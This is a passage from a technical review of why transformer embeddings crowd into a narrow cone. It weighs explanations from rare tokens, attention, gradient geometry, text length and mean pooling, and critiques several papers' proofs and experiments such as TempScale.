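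With tied weights, the offset also enters the first layer with every token, and later layers can pass it on. But Timkey and van Schijndel found that in GPT-2, a single coordinate supplies most of the random-pair cosine in the last layer and very little in the input layer. The last layer therefore does not look like an enlarged copy of its input, and most of its crowding must have another source.

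Differences between rare and common rows do not cancel, so they can affect the hidden states. Common tokens need higher scores than rare ones in nearly every context. A component c that all hidden states share adds c · wᵢ to the score of token i in every context, so it can encode how common each token is. If the rare rows lie together on one side, hidden states that point away from them make all rare tokens less likely. The outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues found in five language models work in much the same way.

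Word prediction could therefore create a shared direction in the last layer's hidden states under any optimizer. This would also explain why the frequent rows crowded after the rare ones in the freezing experiment, since the frequent rows move towards hidden states that already point away from the rare tokens. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this mechanism.

### The case against attention

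Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, looked at hidden states directly. If rare tokens were the only cause, they reasoned, models that read characters or bytes should largely escape the cone. They measured the average cosine between hidden states in five such models, and all five had significant crowding in at least one layer. Models that used only characters or bytes for both input and output seemed to crowd more than the others. (Characters and bytes also differ greatly in frequency, so this weakens the explanation from rare tokens without excluding it.)

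The cone also appeared in some speech and image transformers. In three kinds of speech transformer, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.2 in every layer. Two of the four image transformers had significant crowding, but of the other two, MiT had almost none and ViT had little. Image networks based on convolution, which combines neighboring pixels with fixed weights instead of attention, were mostly isotropic.

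That contrast does less to implicate attention than it seems to, because the convolutional group included CvT, a transformer with convolutions added. The low cosines of CvT, MiT and ViT show that attention can operate without a strong cone. ResNet-50 was the exception in the convolutional group, with crowded layers despite having no attention.

Godey and colleagues also found that, across the layers of some models, including the speech model HuBERT, the average cosine did not correlate with the length of the average hidden state. They conclude that a shared drift does not always explain anisotropy. But a high average cosine always implies a shared direction, by the identity for the average over all pairs. The correlation can fail simply because hidden states are longer in some layers than in others.

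To see what a transformer block does before any training, they fed random token vectors into one with BERT's starting weights. The average cosine similarity between vectors was slightly higher in the output than in the input. They then added the same vector to every input and gradually increased the length of that added vector. As it grew, the attention weights became more concentrated on a few tokens.

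Godey and colleagues followed one BERT model through its saved checkpoints to see whether the same pattern develops in training. In almost every attention head, the average query and the average key came to point in similar directions in the early layers and in opposite directions in the last ones. Their dot product grew in magnitude while attention became sharper. Godey and colleagues propose that training favors sharp attention, which pulls queries and keys away from the origin and so distorts the hidden states.

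The first link in this chain is weaker than it appears. Write each query as the average query plus a deviation, qᵢ = q̄ + q′ᵢ, and each key as kⱼ = k̄ + k′ⱼ. The score that token i gives to token j, before scaling, is

qᵢ · kⱼ = q̄ · k̄ + q′ᵢ · k̄ + q̄ · k′ⱼ + q′ᵢ · k′ⱼ

The softmax compares the scores that one token gives to different tokens j. The first two terms are the same for every j, so they cancel. The first term is the dot product between the average query and the average key, so its growth cannot sharpen attention. A shared query can sharpen attention only through the third term, q̄ · k′ⱼ, which makes all tokens favor the same few keys. That probably explains the result with the untrained block.

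The second link is also uncertain. In BERT, the average query is W_Q x̄ + b_Q, where x̄ is the average hidden state and b_Q is a learned bias. The average query can therefore drift through changes in the bias alone, even if the hidden states don't move. Attention was also sharper in the first layers than in the last, whereas Ethayarajh found that crowding in BERT generally increased towards the higher layers.

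Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they correlated factors without identifying causes, and that sharp attention might be possible without anisotropy. Their measurements show that the cone also occurs in models not trained to predict words, but they don't show that it is inherent to attention. They also did not pool hidden states into text embeddings. Mean pooling would keep any component the hidden states share, but an encoder's later contrastive training can change the size of that component.

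### Large Pythia models as a counterexample

Three months later, *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reported that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces, meaning that their embeddings are spread evenly around the origin. Pythia models are ordinary left-to-right language models trained on text, so this exception is enough to refute the claim that the cone is unavoidable in such models.

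The Pythia family has public checkpoints from throughout training, so Machina and Mercer could track how isotropy develops. They found that anisotropic models do not develop as earlier theories had supposed, and that the large Pythia models optimize their final layer normalization for isotropy. This is mathematically easy because the normalization ends by adding a learned bias to every hidden state, and a suitable bias removes a shared offset just as centering does.

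It is harder to say why the large Pythia models are isotropic and other models are not. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer attribute the difference to the absence of weight tying. With separate input and output tables, drift in the output table no longer enters the first layer. But the smaller Pythia models also have separate tables, so if only the large ones are isotropic, untying cannot be sufficient. The result also seems inconsistent with the 36 outlier dimensions that Macocco and colleagues found in the last layer of Pythia-12B, unless one study measured hidden states before the final normalization and the other after it.

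Model families differ in other ways too, and some of these affect the spread of embeddings. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison of 108 language models with a common design. Batch size strongly influenced the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors uses. So did weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's weights during training. The best models often had a high effective rank, but neither this nor any other geometric measure reliably predicted performance. Because ordinary training settings can change the geometry, a difference between Pythia and GPT-2 cannot safely be attributed to one feature such as weight tying.

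### Gradients that follow the activations

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, look for the cause in the geometry of learning. They assume that, close to any point, embeddings lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A small move of size t along the surface goes mostly in its tangent directions, and curvature pulls it off the tangent plane by an amount proportional to t². On a circle of radius 1, a move of 0.1 along the circle ends about 0.005 from the tangent line.

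The gradient of a layer's weights is computed from the layer's inputs. If the inputs deviate by t along the tangent directions and by t² in the others, the bounds on the corresponding parts of the gradient are also in the ratio t to t². Training then mainly strengthens the layer's response to the tangent directions, which concentrates later gradients even more in those directions. The effect is strongest where t is small, and Bernas and colleagues argue that t is small for common tokens, which training holds close to a fixed position.

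They checked this last step by following rows of the embedding table across checkpoints. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the rows of common tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance from the row's average position. In EuroBERT, a family of multilingual encoders, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger, although the larger model's smallest and largest distances still shifted slightly in the predicted direction. Adam could also explain the pattern in Pythia and SmolLM2, since it scales up the steps for the rows of rare tokens.

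In their main test, Bernas and colleagues examined hidden states in ten models with 160 million to 1.7 billion parameters. For a chosen token and layer, they collected hidden states from the first 30% of training and used their principal directions to approximate the tangent directions. They then compared the gradient along these directions with the gradient along the same number of perpendicular directions. Early in training, the squared gradient was typically at least ten times as large along the principal directions. In the middle layer of the larger EuroBERT model, the ratio was 21, although frequency had only a weak effect on that model's rows. A high ratio therefore does not seem to require a strong frequency effect.

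A further test removed the principal directions from the gradients and recomputed a version of IsoScore. In the middle layer of the larger EuroBERT model, this raised the gradients' isotropy by 24% early in training but only 1.8% late. In Pythia-410m the gain fell from 10.4% to 6.4%, and in that model's last layer, removing them eventually lowered isotropy by 2.8%. Removing perpendicular directions instead made almost no difference.

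The gradients clearly concentrate in a few directions, but this need not mean that they cause the anisotropy. For a layer with inputs xⱼ whose average is μ, the matrix in these tests is

B = Σⱼ δⱼ(xⱼ − μ)ᵀ

where δⱼ is the error signal at the layer's output. If the error signals had nothing to do with the inputs, the expected squared gradient along a direction would still be proportional to the variance of the inputs along it. Principal directions are by definition those with the most variance. An anisotropic cloud of hidden states would therefore produce anisotropic gradients whatever had caused it, and both tests would come out much as they did. A test of cause would have to change the gradients during training, as the experiments with rare tokens and Coupled Adam did.

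The formula also subtracts the average input, so the tests concern an elongated cloud, not the shared offset that gives random pairs a high cosine. The theory holds only for small deviations early in training, but Bernas and colleagues suggest that the shape formed then persists because later updates are smaller. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, by Li, Agrawal and colleagues, reports a rapid collapse of hidden states at the start of training in OLMo and Pythia models. But two more phases followed, and the geometry did not change in a single direction throughout, so the early shape cannot simply have persisted.

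## Longer texts are found to lie closer together, 2023 to 2025

How closely text embeddings crowd together also depends on text length. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, showed this by joining many copies of a sentence into one longer text. Repetition does not normally change what a sentence means, so an encoder should give the sentence and the longer text nearly the same embedding. Tf-idf, an older method that represents a text by weighted word counts, gives both exactly the same vector once the counts are scaled by text length.

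### Repeating a text

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned MiniLM, a small transformer, contrastively on pairs of duplicate questions from Quora. The questions averaged 13.9 tokens, and 98.5% had fewer than 30. With mean pooling, the cosine between "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" was 0.06. Repeating each question 100 times raised it to 0.42. For a closely related pair, about natural language processing and computational linguistics, the same repetition raised the cosine from 0.50 to 0.63. The gap between the related and unrelated pairs shrank from 0.44 to 0.21.

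Repeating the sentences of the STS-B similarity test also generally raised their cosines, but in the original MiniLM, before contrastive training, it lowered them. Repetition also brought a text's token embeddings closer to their average in the fine-tuned model and moved them apart in the original. Xiao and colleagues conclude that contrastive training spreads embeddings evenly only within the range of text lengths it covered.

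Xiao and colleagues explain the effect through attention. If a token's position makes no difference, all copies of a word get equal attention when a text is repeated. Their combined share would stay the same without the single [CLS] token that the model adds at the start. That token is not repeated, so its share shrinks almost to nothing and the words divide what it loses. If [CLS] had 20% of the attention, one word 30% and another 10%, then after 100 copies the two words would have about 37% and 12%. Xiao and colleagues stress that the dominant word gains more, but both words gain by the same factor, about 1.25. The derivation therefore shows that [CLS] loses influence, but not that dominant words increasingly outweigh the rest.

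Position may matter more than they assume. To justify ignoring it, they shuffled the words of one sentence in each pair and compared the distribution of cosines before and after. The divergence between the two distributions (0 if they are identical) fell from 0.766 for the original MiniLM to 0.258 for a contrastively trained version. But shuffling only moves words among positions the sentence already occupied. A hundred copies of a text fill hundreds of positions that fine-tuning on short questions hardly reached. MiniLM adds the same position vectors to every text, so these could give the repeated texts something in common.

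Xiao and colleagues tried to remedy this with LA(SER)³, a training method that matches a sentence with itself repeated a random number of times. They tested it on 14 search collections with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first ten results. A six-layer MiniLM trained on Wikipedia sentences averaged 0.126 with SimCSE's method and 0.182 with LA(SER)³. Capping the training inputs at 64 tokens instead of 256 still gave 0.178, so most of the gain did not depend on long training texts. On another training set, LA(SER)³ raised the average only from 0.118 to 0.127, and it lowered the average from 0.113 to 0.101 when training used a random sentence from each document instead of the first.

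### Length collapse in ordinary texts

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in PLM-based Models*, studied ordinary texts of different lengths and called the crowding of long ones "length collapse". To measure its practical harm, they first trained a simple classifier to tell from the embedding of an IMDb film review whether the review was positive or negative. Random guessing is right about half the time. The table shows the classifier's accuracy in percent by the number of tokens in the review.

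| Encoder | Under 100 | 100–199 | 200–299 | 300–399 | 400–499 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 59.8 | 56.9 | 55.3 | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| GIST | 62.2 | 60.9 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 56.7 |
| E5-4K | 72.2 | 65.8 | 63.4 | 63.3 | 62.5 |
| BGE | 75.6 | 69.7 | 64.2 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| GTR | 75.8 | 71.0 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 66.5 |

E5-4K is a version of E5 that accepts about 4,000 tokens. The others accept 512, so every review in the table fits.

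The mean cosine between BGE's embeddings of medical documents also rose with length. To hold the subject constant, Zhou and colleagues had a language model write two shorter versions of each document, cutting the average length from 670 words to 121 and then 37. In a two-dimensional plot, the longer versions lay closer to the center. This is weak evidence of crowding because the plot used t-SNE, which preserves neighbors much better than overall distances. A 37-word summary also leaves out much of the full document's content, so the versions differ in more than length.

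Three encoders built on large language models showed the same tendency on much longer texts. The table gives the mean cosine between texts in each length range for collections derived from two question-answering datasets (NQ and HotpotQA) and for a set of long instructions.

| Encoder | Collection | 0–1,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 2,000–3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 | NQ | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
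| NV-Embed-v2 | HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | LongAlpaca | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | NQ | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | HotpotQA | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | LongAlpaca | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | NQ | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | LongAlpaca | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

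The rise varies widely. On NQ it was 0.27 for NV-Embed-v2 but only 0.03 for e5-mistral, which already had a high baseline.

Long and short texts in such collections can differ in subject and style as well as length. Liu and Shu later avoided this problem by cutting the same Reddit comments to different lengths, and similarity still rose with length.

Zhou and colleagues also embedded pairs of texts with no words in common, one repeating "dog" up to 200 times and the other repeating "cat" equally often. The two embeddings drew closer as the repetitions increased. Their cosine similarity ranged between about 0.4 and nearly 1 for BGE, and between about 0.66 and 0.74 for GTR.

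### Attention as a low-pass filter

Zhou and colleagues attribute length collapse to self-attention. Their theory builds on Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), who analyzed image transformers in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*. Fourier analysis splits a signal into waves of different frequencies. Here the signal is one coordinate of the token embeddings, read from the first token to the last. Its zero-frequency part does not vary along the text, so it is simply the average over all tokens. Everything else counts as high-frequency. For n tokens with vectors x₁, …, xₙ, the split is

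xᵢ = x̄ + x′ᵢ, with x̄ = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n

A low-pass filter, in the sense used here, is an operation that, when repeated, shrinks the differences x′ᵢ toward zero relative to the average. Attention does this because its softmax weights make each new vector a weighted average of the old ones. If two tokens have the values 1 and 3, and each gives 75% of its attention to itself and 25% to the other, their values become 1.5 and 2.5, then 1.75 and 2.25. The average stays at 2 while the difference halves at every step. Wang and colleagues prove that any softmax attention matrix, applied repeatedly, eventually leaves only a constant signal.

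Repeated filtering makes all tokens alike, which is called rank collapse. In *Attention is Not All You Need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) derived a bound on how fast this happens in a network made only of attention layers. Under the bound, each layer roughly cubes the remaining differences between tokens, so small differences vanish within a few layers. The collapse speeds up because, as tokens become more similar, they produce more uniform attention weights, which mix them faster. Wang and colleagues suggest that the proof may be deficient or rest on unstated assumptions, and they give a slower rate.

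Real transformers also have skip connections, which add each layer's output to the token's previous vector, so that vector can survive. Dong and colleagues found that skip connections were crucial to preventing rank collapse and that feed-forward networks slowed it, but that layer normalization made no difference. Wang and colleagues agree that skip connections help but argue that the differences between tokens are still diluted with each added layer.

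Both papers are about depth. Zhou and colleagues apply the same idea to length and argue that a single layer filters more strongly when the text is longer. They measure the strength of the filter with a number σ_a. To compute it, subtract the average of each column of the attention matrix A and take the largest singular value of the result, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. If D is the overall size of the differences between tokens, then

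D after attention ≤ σ_a · w · D before attention

where w is the most that the layer's value matrix can stretch a vector. This inequality is correct. A smaller σ_a means that fewer of the differences can survive, so the theory needs σ_a to fall as n grows.

### Whether σ_a falls with length

The proof that σ_a falls does not work. Zhou and colleagues assume that the attention scores are independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ². They first bound σ_a by the Frobenius norm of A, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This step is valid. They then derive

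σ_a ≤ √( n / (2√(1 + e^(−2σ²)) (n − 1)^(3/2) + 1) )

With σ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.22 for a text of 100 tokens. But the Frobenius norm of an attention matrix is always at least 1. Each row has n weights that sum to 1, so their squares sum to at least 1/n, and the squares across all n rows sum to at least 1.

The mistake occurs where the derivation replaces a sum of n log-normal variables (exponentials of Gaussian ones) with a single log-normal variable. If each exponent has variance s², the exponent of the replacement should have variance ln(1 + (e^(s²) − 1)/n). Zhou and colleagues drop the 1 inside the logarithm, which makes the variance negative for large n. Without that error, the Frobenius norm is about e^(σ²/2), or 1.65 for σ = 1, and hardly changes with length, so no bound that relies on it can show a decline.

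The conclusion still holds for independent random scores, by a different argument. The average weight is 1/n, and the weights vary around it with a standard deviation of about √(e^(σ²) − 1)/n. A large n × n matrix of independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation s has a largest singular value of about 2s√n. So for long texts

σ_a ≈ 2√((e^(σ²) − 1)/n)

With σ = 1, this gives 0.26 for 100 tokens and 0.13 for 400. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) prove a theorem of this kind in *Mind the Gap*, for one attention layer with random weights and mutually perpendicular input vectors. As the text grows, the largest singular value of the attention matrix approaches 1 and the second falls in proportion to 1/√n. The output vectors of different tokens therefore become nearly identical, which they call rank collapse in width. They found the same pattern when they fed real text to untrained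 models of the BERT family. (Wang and colleagues' rate is no help here. Their bound for the attention matrix is never below 1, and it rises with length.)

Training makes attention far from random, and σ_a can then do almost anything:

- If every token attends only to the one before it, σ_a is about 1 at any length.
- If every token attends only to the first token, σ_a is 0 at any length.
- If half the tokens attend only to one token and half only to another, σ_a is √(n/2), which rises from 7 for 100 tokens to 14 for 400.

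Whether σ_a falls in a trained encoder must therefore be measured. Zhou and colleagues computed it for the last layer of their five encoders, using medical documents of up to 500 tokens. It fell with length in ANCE, GTR, GIST and BGE but rose in E5-4K, which they suggest may be due to unusual attention patterns in that model's deep layers. Yet E5-4K also lost accuracy on longer reviews, and its embeddings of repeated "dog" and "cat" also converged. Evidently, neither effect requires σ_a to fall in the last layer, though earlier layers might behave differently.

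The experiments with repeated text do not fit the theory well either. The decline in σ_a depends on each new token adding new, independent scores, and copied tokens add none. If position and special tokens make no difference, repeating a text 100 times leaves σ_a unchanged. Stronger filtering of this kind therefore cannot explain why repetition raised the similarity of Xiao and colleagues' two questions. An effect built into attention also should not have run in the opposite direction in the same model before contrastive training.

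Filtering and averaging also don't easily explain why the texts of repeated "dog" and "cat" converge. All the tokens in "dog dog dog" start out the same except for their positions, so there is almost nothing to filter, and averaging identical vectors gives the same vector however many there are. The convergence must come from position, from special tokens, or from how these interact with input unlike anything in training. GTR's small change fits this, because it is built on T5, a transformer that does not add position vectors to its tokens.

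### From one text to two

Even a perfect filter would only make the tokens within each text identical. Suppose the tokens of one text average to (1, 0) and those of another to (0, 1). Perfect filtering turns every token of the first text into (1, 0) and every token of the second into (0, 1), so the cosine between the two texts is still 0. Different texts become similar only if their averages are similar too.

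Zhou and colleagues add the assumption that the average word embedding is much the same in all natural-language texts. Their proof then replaces the dot product of two texts' averages with the square of a single constant, which amounts to assuming that the averages point the same way. To support the assumption, they averaged the vectors in BGE's embedding table over the words of each text. The mean cosine between these averages was above 0.9 and rose with text length in all three collections tested.

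This supports the assumption but weakens the case that attention is the cause, because vectors from the embedding table have not passed through any attention layer. Averaging alone made longer texts more alike. This is expected if texts draw their words from roughly the same distribution, since an average over more words comes closer to the average of the whole language. Zhou and colleagues still maintain that stronger filtering is the main cause, citing their experiment with "dog" and "cat".

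Mean pooling creates a further difficulty. The differences x′ᵢ sum to zero by definition, so averaging the last layer's tokens removes them whether or not attention has already weakened them. Filtering in earlier layers can still matter, because later layers compute new vectors from the differences that remain. It can matter more directly in encoders such as BGE that use the [CLS] vector, because that vector includes the token's own difference from the average.

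Gao and colleagues call the observations about attention "important, but incomplete" and propose that the main cause is pooling together with changes of meaning within a text.

### TempScale

Zhou and colleagues also tested their theory with TempScale, a remedy that needs no retraining. It divides all attention scores by a temperature τ below 1 before the softmax, which concentrates each token's attention on fewer tokens. With τ = 0.5, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the weights change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02.

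Sharper attention filters less, so σ_a rises. For random scores, TempScale widens the gap in σ_a between long and short texts, which it is supposed to narrow. Dividing the scores by 0.8 raises σ_a from 0.26 to 0.39 at 100 tokens and from 0.13 to 0.19 at 400, while the ratio between the two lengths stays at 2.

They tested TempScale on 43 datasets covering seven kinds of task, including four retrieval datasets with very long documents from the LongEmbed benchmark. In each cell, the score without TempScale comes first.

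| Encoder | Average over seven kinds of task | LongEmbed retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 42.04, 42.21 | 34.02, 34.07 |
| GTR | 45.44, 45.76 | 37.33, 37.33 |
| GIST | 50.08, 50.33 | 38.21, 38.35 |
| BGE | 50.28, 50.63 | 37.46, 38.73 |
| E5-4K | 48.83, 49.55 | 56.01, 56.88 |

Zhou and colleagues report an average gain of 0.94% relative to the original scores. In absolute terms, the encoders gained 0.2 to 0.7 points. The researchers chose each encoder's temperature from seven values by performance on a single task. One of those values was 1, which leaves the encoder unchanged, so TempScale could not do worse than the original on that task.

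On LongEmbed, nearly all the gain came from BGE and E5-4K. Only E5-4K could process more than the first 512 tokens of these documents, which include meeting transcripts that average 53,000 characters. The results for the other four encoders therefore don't show whether TempScale helps with texts that long.

The ranks of long relevant documents in search results give more direct evidence. On SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, a temperature of 0.8 improved the average rank of such documents from 67 to 39 with E5-4K and from 82 to 72 with GTR, but worsened it slightly with ANCE, from 81 to 82. E5-4K improved most, yet it was the only encoder whose σ_a rose with length, so TempScale may help for some reason other than the proposed one. TempScale also slightly increased crowding on two sets of short sentences, where the mean cosine of random pairs rose from 0.871 to 0.874 and from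 0.888 to 0.890.

If filtering grows stronger with length, then sharpening attention more for longer texts should work better than using one temperature for all. Zhou and colleagues tested this by multiplying the scores by 1 + λ log n. With λ = 0.01, which sharpens attention by about 6% for a text of 400 tokens, BGE's average changed from 52.73 to 52.65. With λ = 0.1, or about 60% at that length, it fell to 52.36. (These averages give more weight to short-document retrieval than those in the table.) They attribute the result to different temperatures putting long and short texts into different distributions. That is possible, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the two already have different distributions and need a correction to bring them together. In their other tests, however, longer texts did best at lower temperatures.

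Zhou and colleagues also compared TempScale with BERT-flow and whitening. BERT-flow lowered BGE's average from 52.73 to 52.16, and whitening lowered it to 9.94. Whitening lowered BGE's sentence similarity score from 75.9 to 1.6, so its ranking had almost nothing to do with the human ratings. Whitened BERT embeddings had done far better in Gao, Yao and Chen's tests, so scores this low probably result from how Zhou and colleagues fitted the whitening, for instance to too few texts, and are weak evidence about whether whitening can correct for length.

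### Other reasons for poor results on long texts

Long film reviews may be harder to classify because they retell the plot or weigh good points against bad ones, and this could explain the drop in accuracy without crowding. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the encoders with people or with a classifier that reads the whole review. Either comparison would show how much harder the long reviews are. A trained classifier can ignore a shared offset, so crowding would lower accuracy substantially only if it removed information about the verdict or made that information depend on length.

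Encoders may also give too much weight to the beginning of a text. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted meaningless placeholder text at the start, middle or end of documents from five collections, including medical papers, essays and product reviews. They then measured the cosine between each document's embeddings before and after the insertion. The table shows the average cosine when the inserted text was a fifth as long as the document, for encoders that represent position in three different ways.

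| How the encoder represents position | Insertion at start | Insertion at end |
|---|---|---|
| A vector added to each token | 0.885 | 0.963 |
| A rotation of each token's query and key | 0.819 | 0.968 |
| A penalty on attention to distant tokens | 0.981 | 0.999 |

Removing text gave a similar result. Median similarity was 10.6% lower after deleting the first half of a document's sentences than after deleting the last half.

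Truncation may exaggerate these differences. Lee and colleagues cut off the end of any document that was too long for an encoder. If a document already fills the encoder's window, text added at the end never reaches the model, whereas text added at the start pushes out some of the original. The comparison is fair only for documents that still fit after the text is added.

In a second test, Lee and colleagues approximated each document's embedding as a weighted sum of its sentence embeddings. These sums accounted for 87.6% of the variance on average, and sentences near the start tended to get larger weights. The pattern persisted when they shuffled the sentences before embedding the document, so it is not only because writers put the important points first. In shuffled documents, the correlation between position and weight was −0.13, −0.12 and −0.08 for the three kinds of encoder.

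These correlations are weak and could be partly an artifact. Only long documents have a fiftieth sentence, and each sentence in a long document has a small share of the total weight. Pooling documents of different lengths therefore produces a negative correlation between position and weight even if an encoder treats all positions alike. The weights also declined when Lee and colleagues grouped documents by length, which is better evidence that encoders give later sentences less weight.

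Lee and colleagues suspect that truncation during training causes the bias. If developers cut off the ends of long training texts, a model is trained on early positions far more often than late ones. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) describes another proposed explanation, from a 2024 study of web search by Coelho and others. They attribute the bias to contrastive training combined with the habit, common in news writing, of putting the most important information first.

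A bias towards the opening could explain why encoders do worse on long texts, since they would miss much of what comes later, such as the verdict that often ends a film review. But the bias does not explain why long texts lie closer together. If an encoder ignored everything after the first 100 tokens, 500-token texts would be as spread out as the same texts cut to 100 tokens. The loss of accuracy and the crowding may therefore have different causes, even though both increase with length.

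One study, Foland's *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025), concluded that length alone was unlikely to shift cosine similarity much. Foland proposed scoring a summary by how much of the original's meaning it keeps for its length. The score uses cosine similarity to measure meaning, so it works only if length itself does not affect the cosine. To check this, Foland had a language model write four concise and four wordy paraphrases of each of 490 paragraphs, most of them 40 to 100 words long. Foland embedded all 4,410 texts with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a widely used contrastively trained encoder, and correlated each embedding coordinate with the text's length relative to the original paragraph. The correlations centered on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2, and none exceeded 0.45 in absolute value.

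The correlations are larger than that conclusion suggests. If length and the coordinates were unrelated, the correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.015 across 4,410 independent texts, and still only 0.045 if each paragraph and its paraphrases counted as a single text. Many coordinates therefore seem to carry some information about length, and weak correlations across hundreds of coordinates can add up. However, Foland also checked the principal components and found no strong correlation there either.

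A second check found no significant trend in the summary scores as the original texts got longer, and put an upper limit of about 10% per 500 tokens on any such trend. But neither check tested for length collapse, in which random long texts have higher cosines than random short ones. The study suggests that comparing a paragraph with its own paraphrase or summary is fairly safe with this encoder, at least up to a few hundred words.

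## Pooling is proposed as the main cause, 2026

Averaging can give long texts similar embeddings even if nothing inside the encoder depends on length. Several papers from 2026 therefore attribute the crowding of long texts more to pooling than to attention.

### What averaging does by itself

Suppose each text has m sentences, each sentence has a vector of length 1, and each text's embedding is the average of its sentence vectors. Let w be the mean cosine between different sentences of the same text, and b the mean cosine between sentences of different texts.

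The dot product of two texts' averages is the mean over all pairs of sentences, one from each text, so it is b at any length. By the identity that links a mean cosine to the average vector, the squared length of one average is w + (1 − w)/m. The cosine of two averaged texts is therefore about

b / (w + (1 − w)/m)

Only the bottom of this fraction depends on length. As a text grows, the parts in which its sentences differ cancel, the average gets shorter, and the cosine rises because it divides by that length. With b = 0.2, the formula gives:

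| Kind of text | w | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Coherent text | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| One sentence repeated | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If b were 0, every entry would be 0, because averaging only amplifies a shared direction that already exists. As texts get longer, the cosine approaches b/w, so it stays well below 1 for texts that keep to their subject.

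How much the cosine rises also depends on the baseline. For ten unrelated sentences, the rise is largest at b = 0.24, where averaging lifts the cosine to 0.76. A baseline of 0.9 rises only to 0.99, and a baseline of 0.01 only to 0.09.

Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derive the same effect for tokens. They treat each token embedding as a shared vector plus random noise. For texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine of the averages is about

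1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))

where ρ is the squared length of the noise divided by that of the shared vector. For texts of equal length this is the formula above with w = b = 1/(1 + ρ).

They checked it on random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, without a model or any text. In that simulation ρ was about 41, so two single tokens would have a cosine of 0.02, while the averages of two 100-token texts would have a cosine of 0.71. Averaging alone is therefore enough to produce a strong length effect.

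Mitra and Kumar call ρ the degree of anisotropy and conclude that the effect grows in proportion to it. This is backwards, since ρ falls as the shared vector grows and the cone narrows. They also describe transformers as having a shared vector much longer than the noise, but in their simulation the noise was about six times as long as the shared vector. If the shared vector were much longer, single tokens would already have cosines near 1, and averaging could raise them almost no further.

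Text length can also affect an embedding made without averaging. Mitra and Kumar paired 400 captions of different lengths with one fixed image of random noise and embedded them with CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images and text. Caption length explained 21% of the variance in the cosine similarity between caption and image when they used the caption's end token, CLIP's normal method, and less than 1% when they averaged the tokens. This shows that a single token's vector can change with length, but the test does not measure crowding because it compares captions with an image rather than with one another.

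### Two theorems about pooling

Gao and colleagues, the Rutgers University group behind *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, make the strongest case that pooling is the main cause. Their first theorem concerns a single text. In the notation used here, the mean cosine between the average of k sentences and the sentences themselves is

√(w + (1 − w)/k)

For ten sentences, this is 0.53 when w is 0.2, 0.74 when w is 0.5, and 1 when all ten are the same. The more varied the text, the less its embedding resembles that of any one sentence, which the paper calls semantic dilution.

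Real encoders process the whole text together, so Gao and colleagues tested whether the pattern still holds for them. They joined ten sentences into one text and compared its embedding with those of the separate sentences. The sentences were consecutive, scattered through one document, or drawn at random from the whole corpus. The more varied the sentences were, the farther their embeddings lay on average from the text embedding, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 across five encoders and five corpora.

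This is good evidence of dilution, but dilution is not specific to averaging. The mean cosine between any vector of length 1 and the ten sentences is that vector's dot product with their average, so the vector closest to the sentences overall is the one that points along the average. Dilution therefore comes from using one vector for a varied text, and it is at least as strong in encoders that use the first or last token. The main encoder in these experiments, bge-large, is normally used with its [CLS] vector, although Gao and colleagues list its family under mean pooling.

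The second theorem concerns a collection of sentence vectors of length 1, each replaced by the average of itself and k others drawn at random from the collection. Gao and colleagues prove that this raises the mean dot product between vectors, and that a larger k raises it more. They conclude that pooling guarantees collapse.

The proof is correct for dot products, but the effect is tiny. By their own formula the rise is

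(1 − α²)(1 − S)/n, with α = (n − 1 − k) / ((k + 1)(n − 1))

so it can never exceed (1 − S)/n. With 5,000 sentences and S = 0.5, that is 0.0001. The rise exists at all only because two averages sometimes include the same sentence, which hardly ever happens in a large collection.

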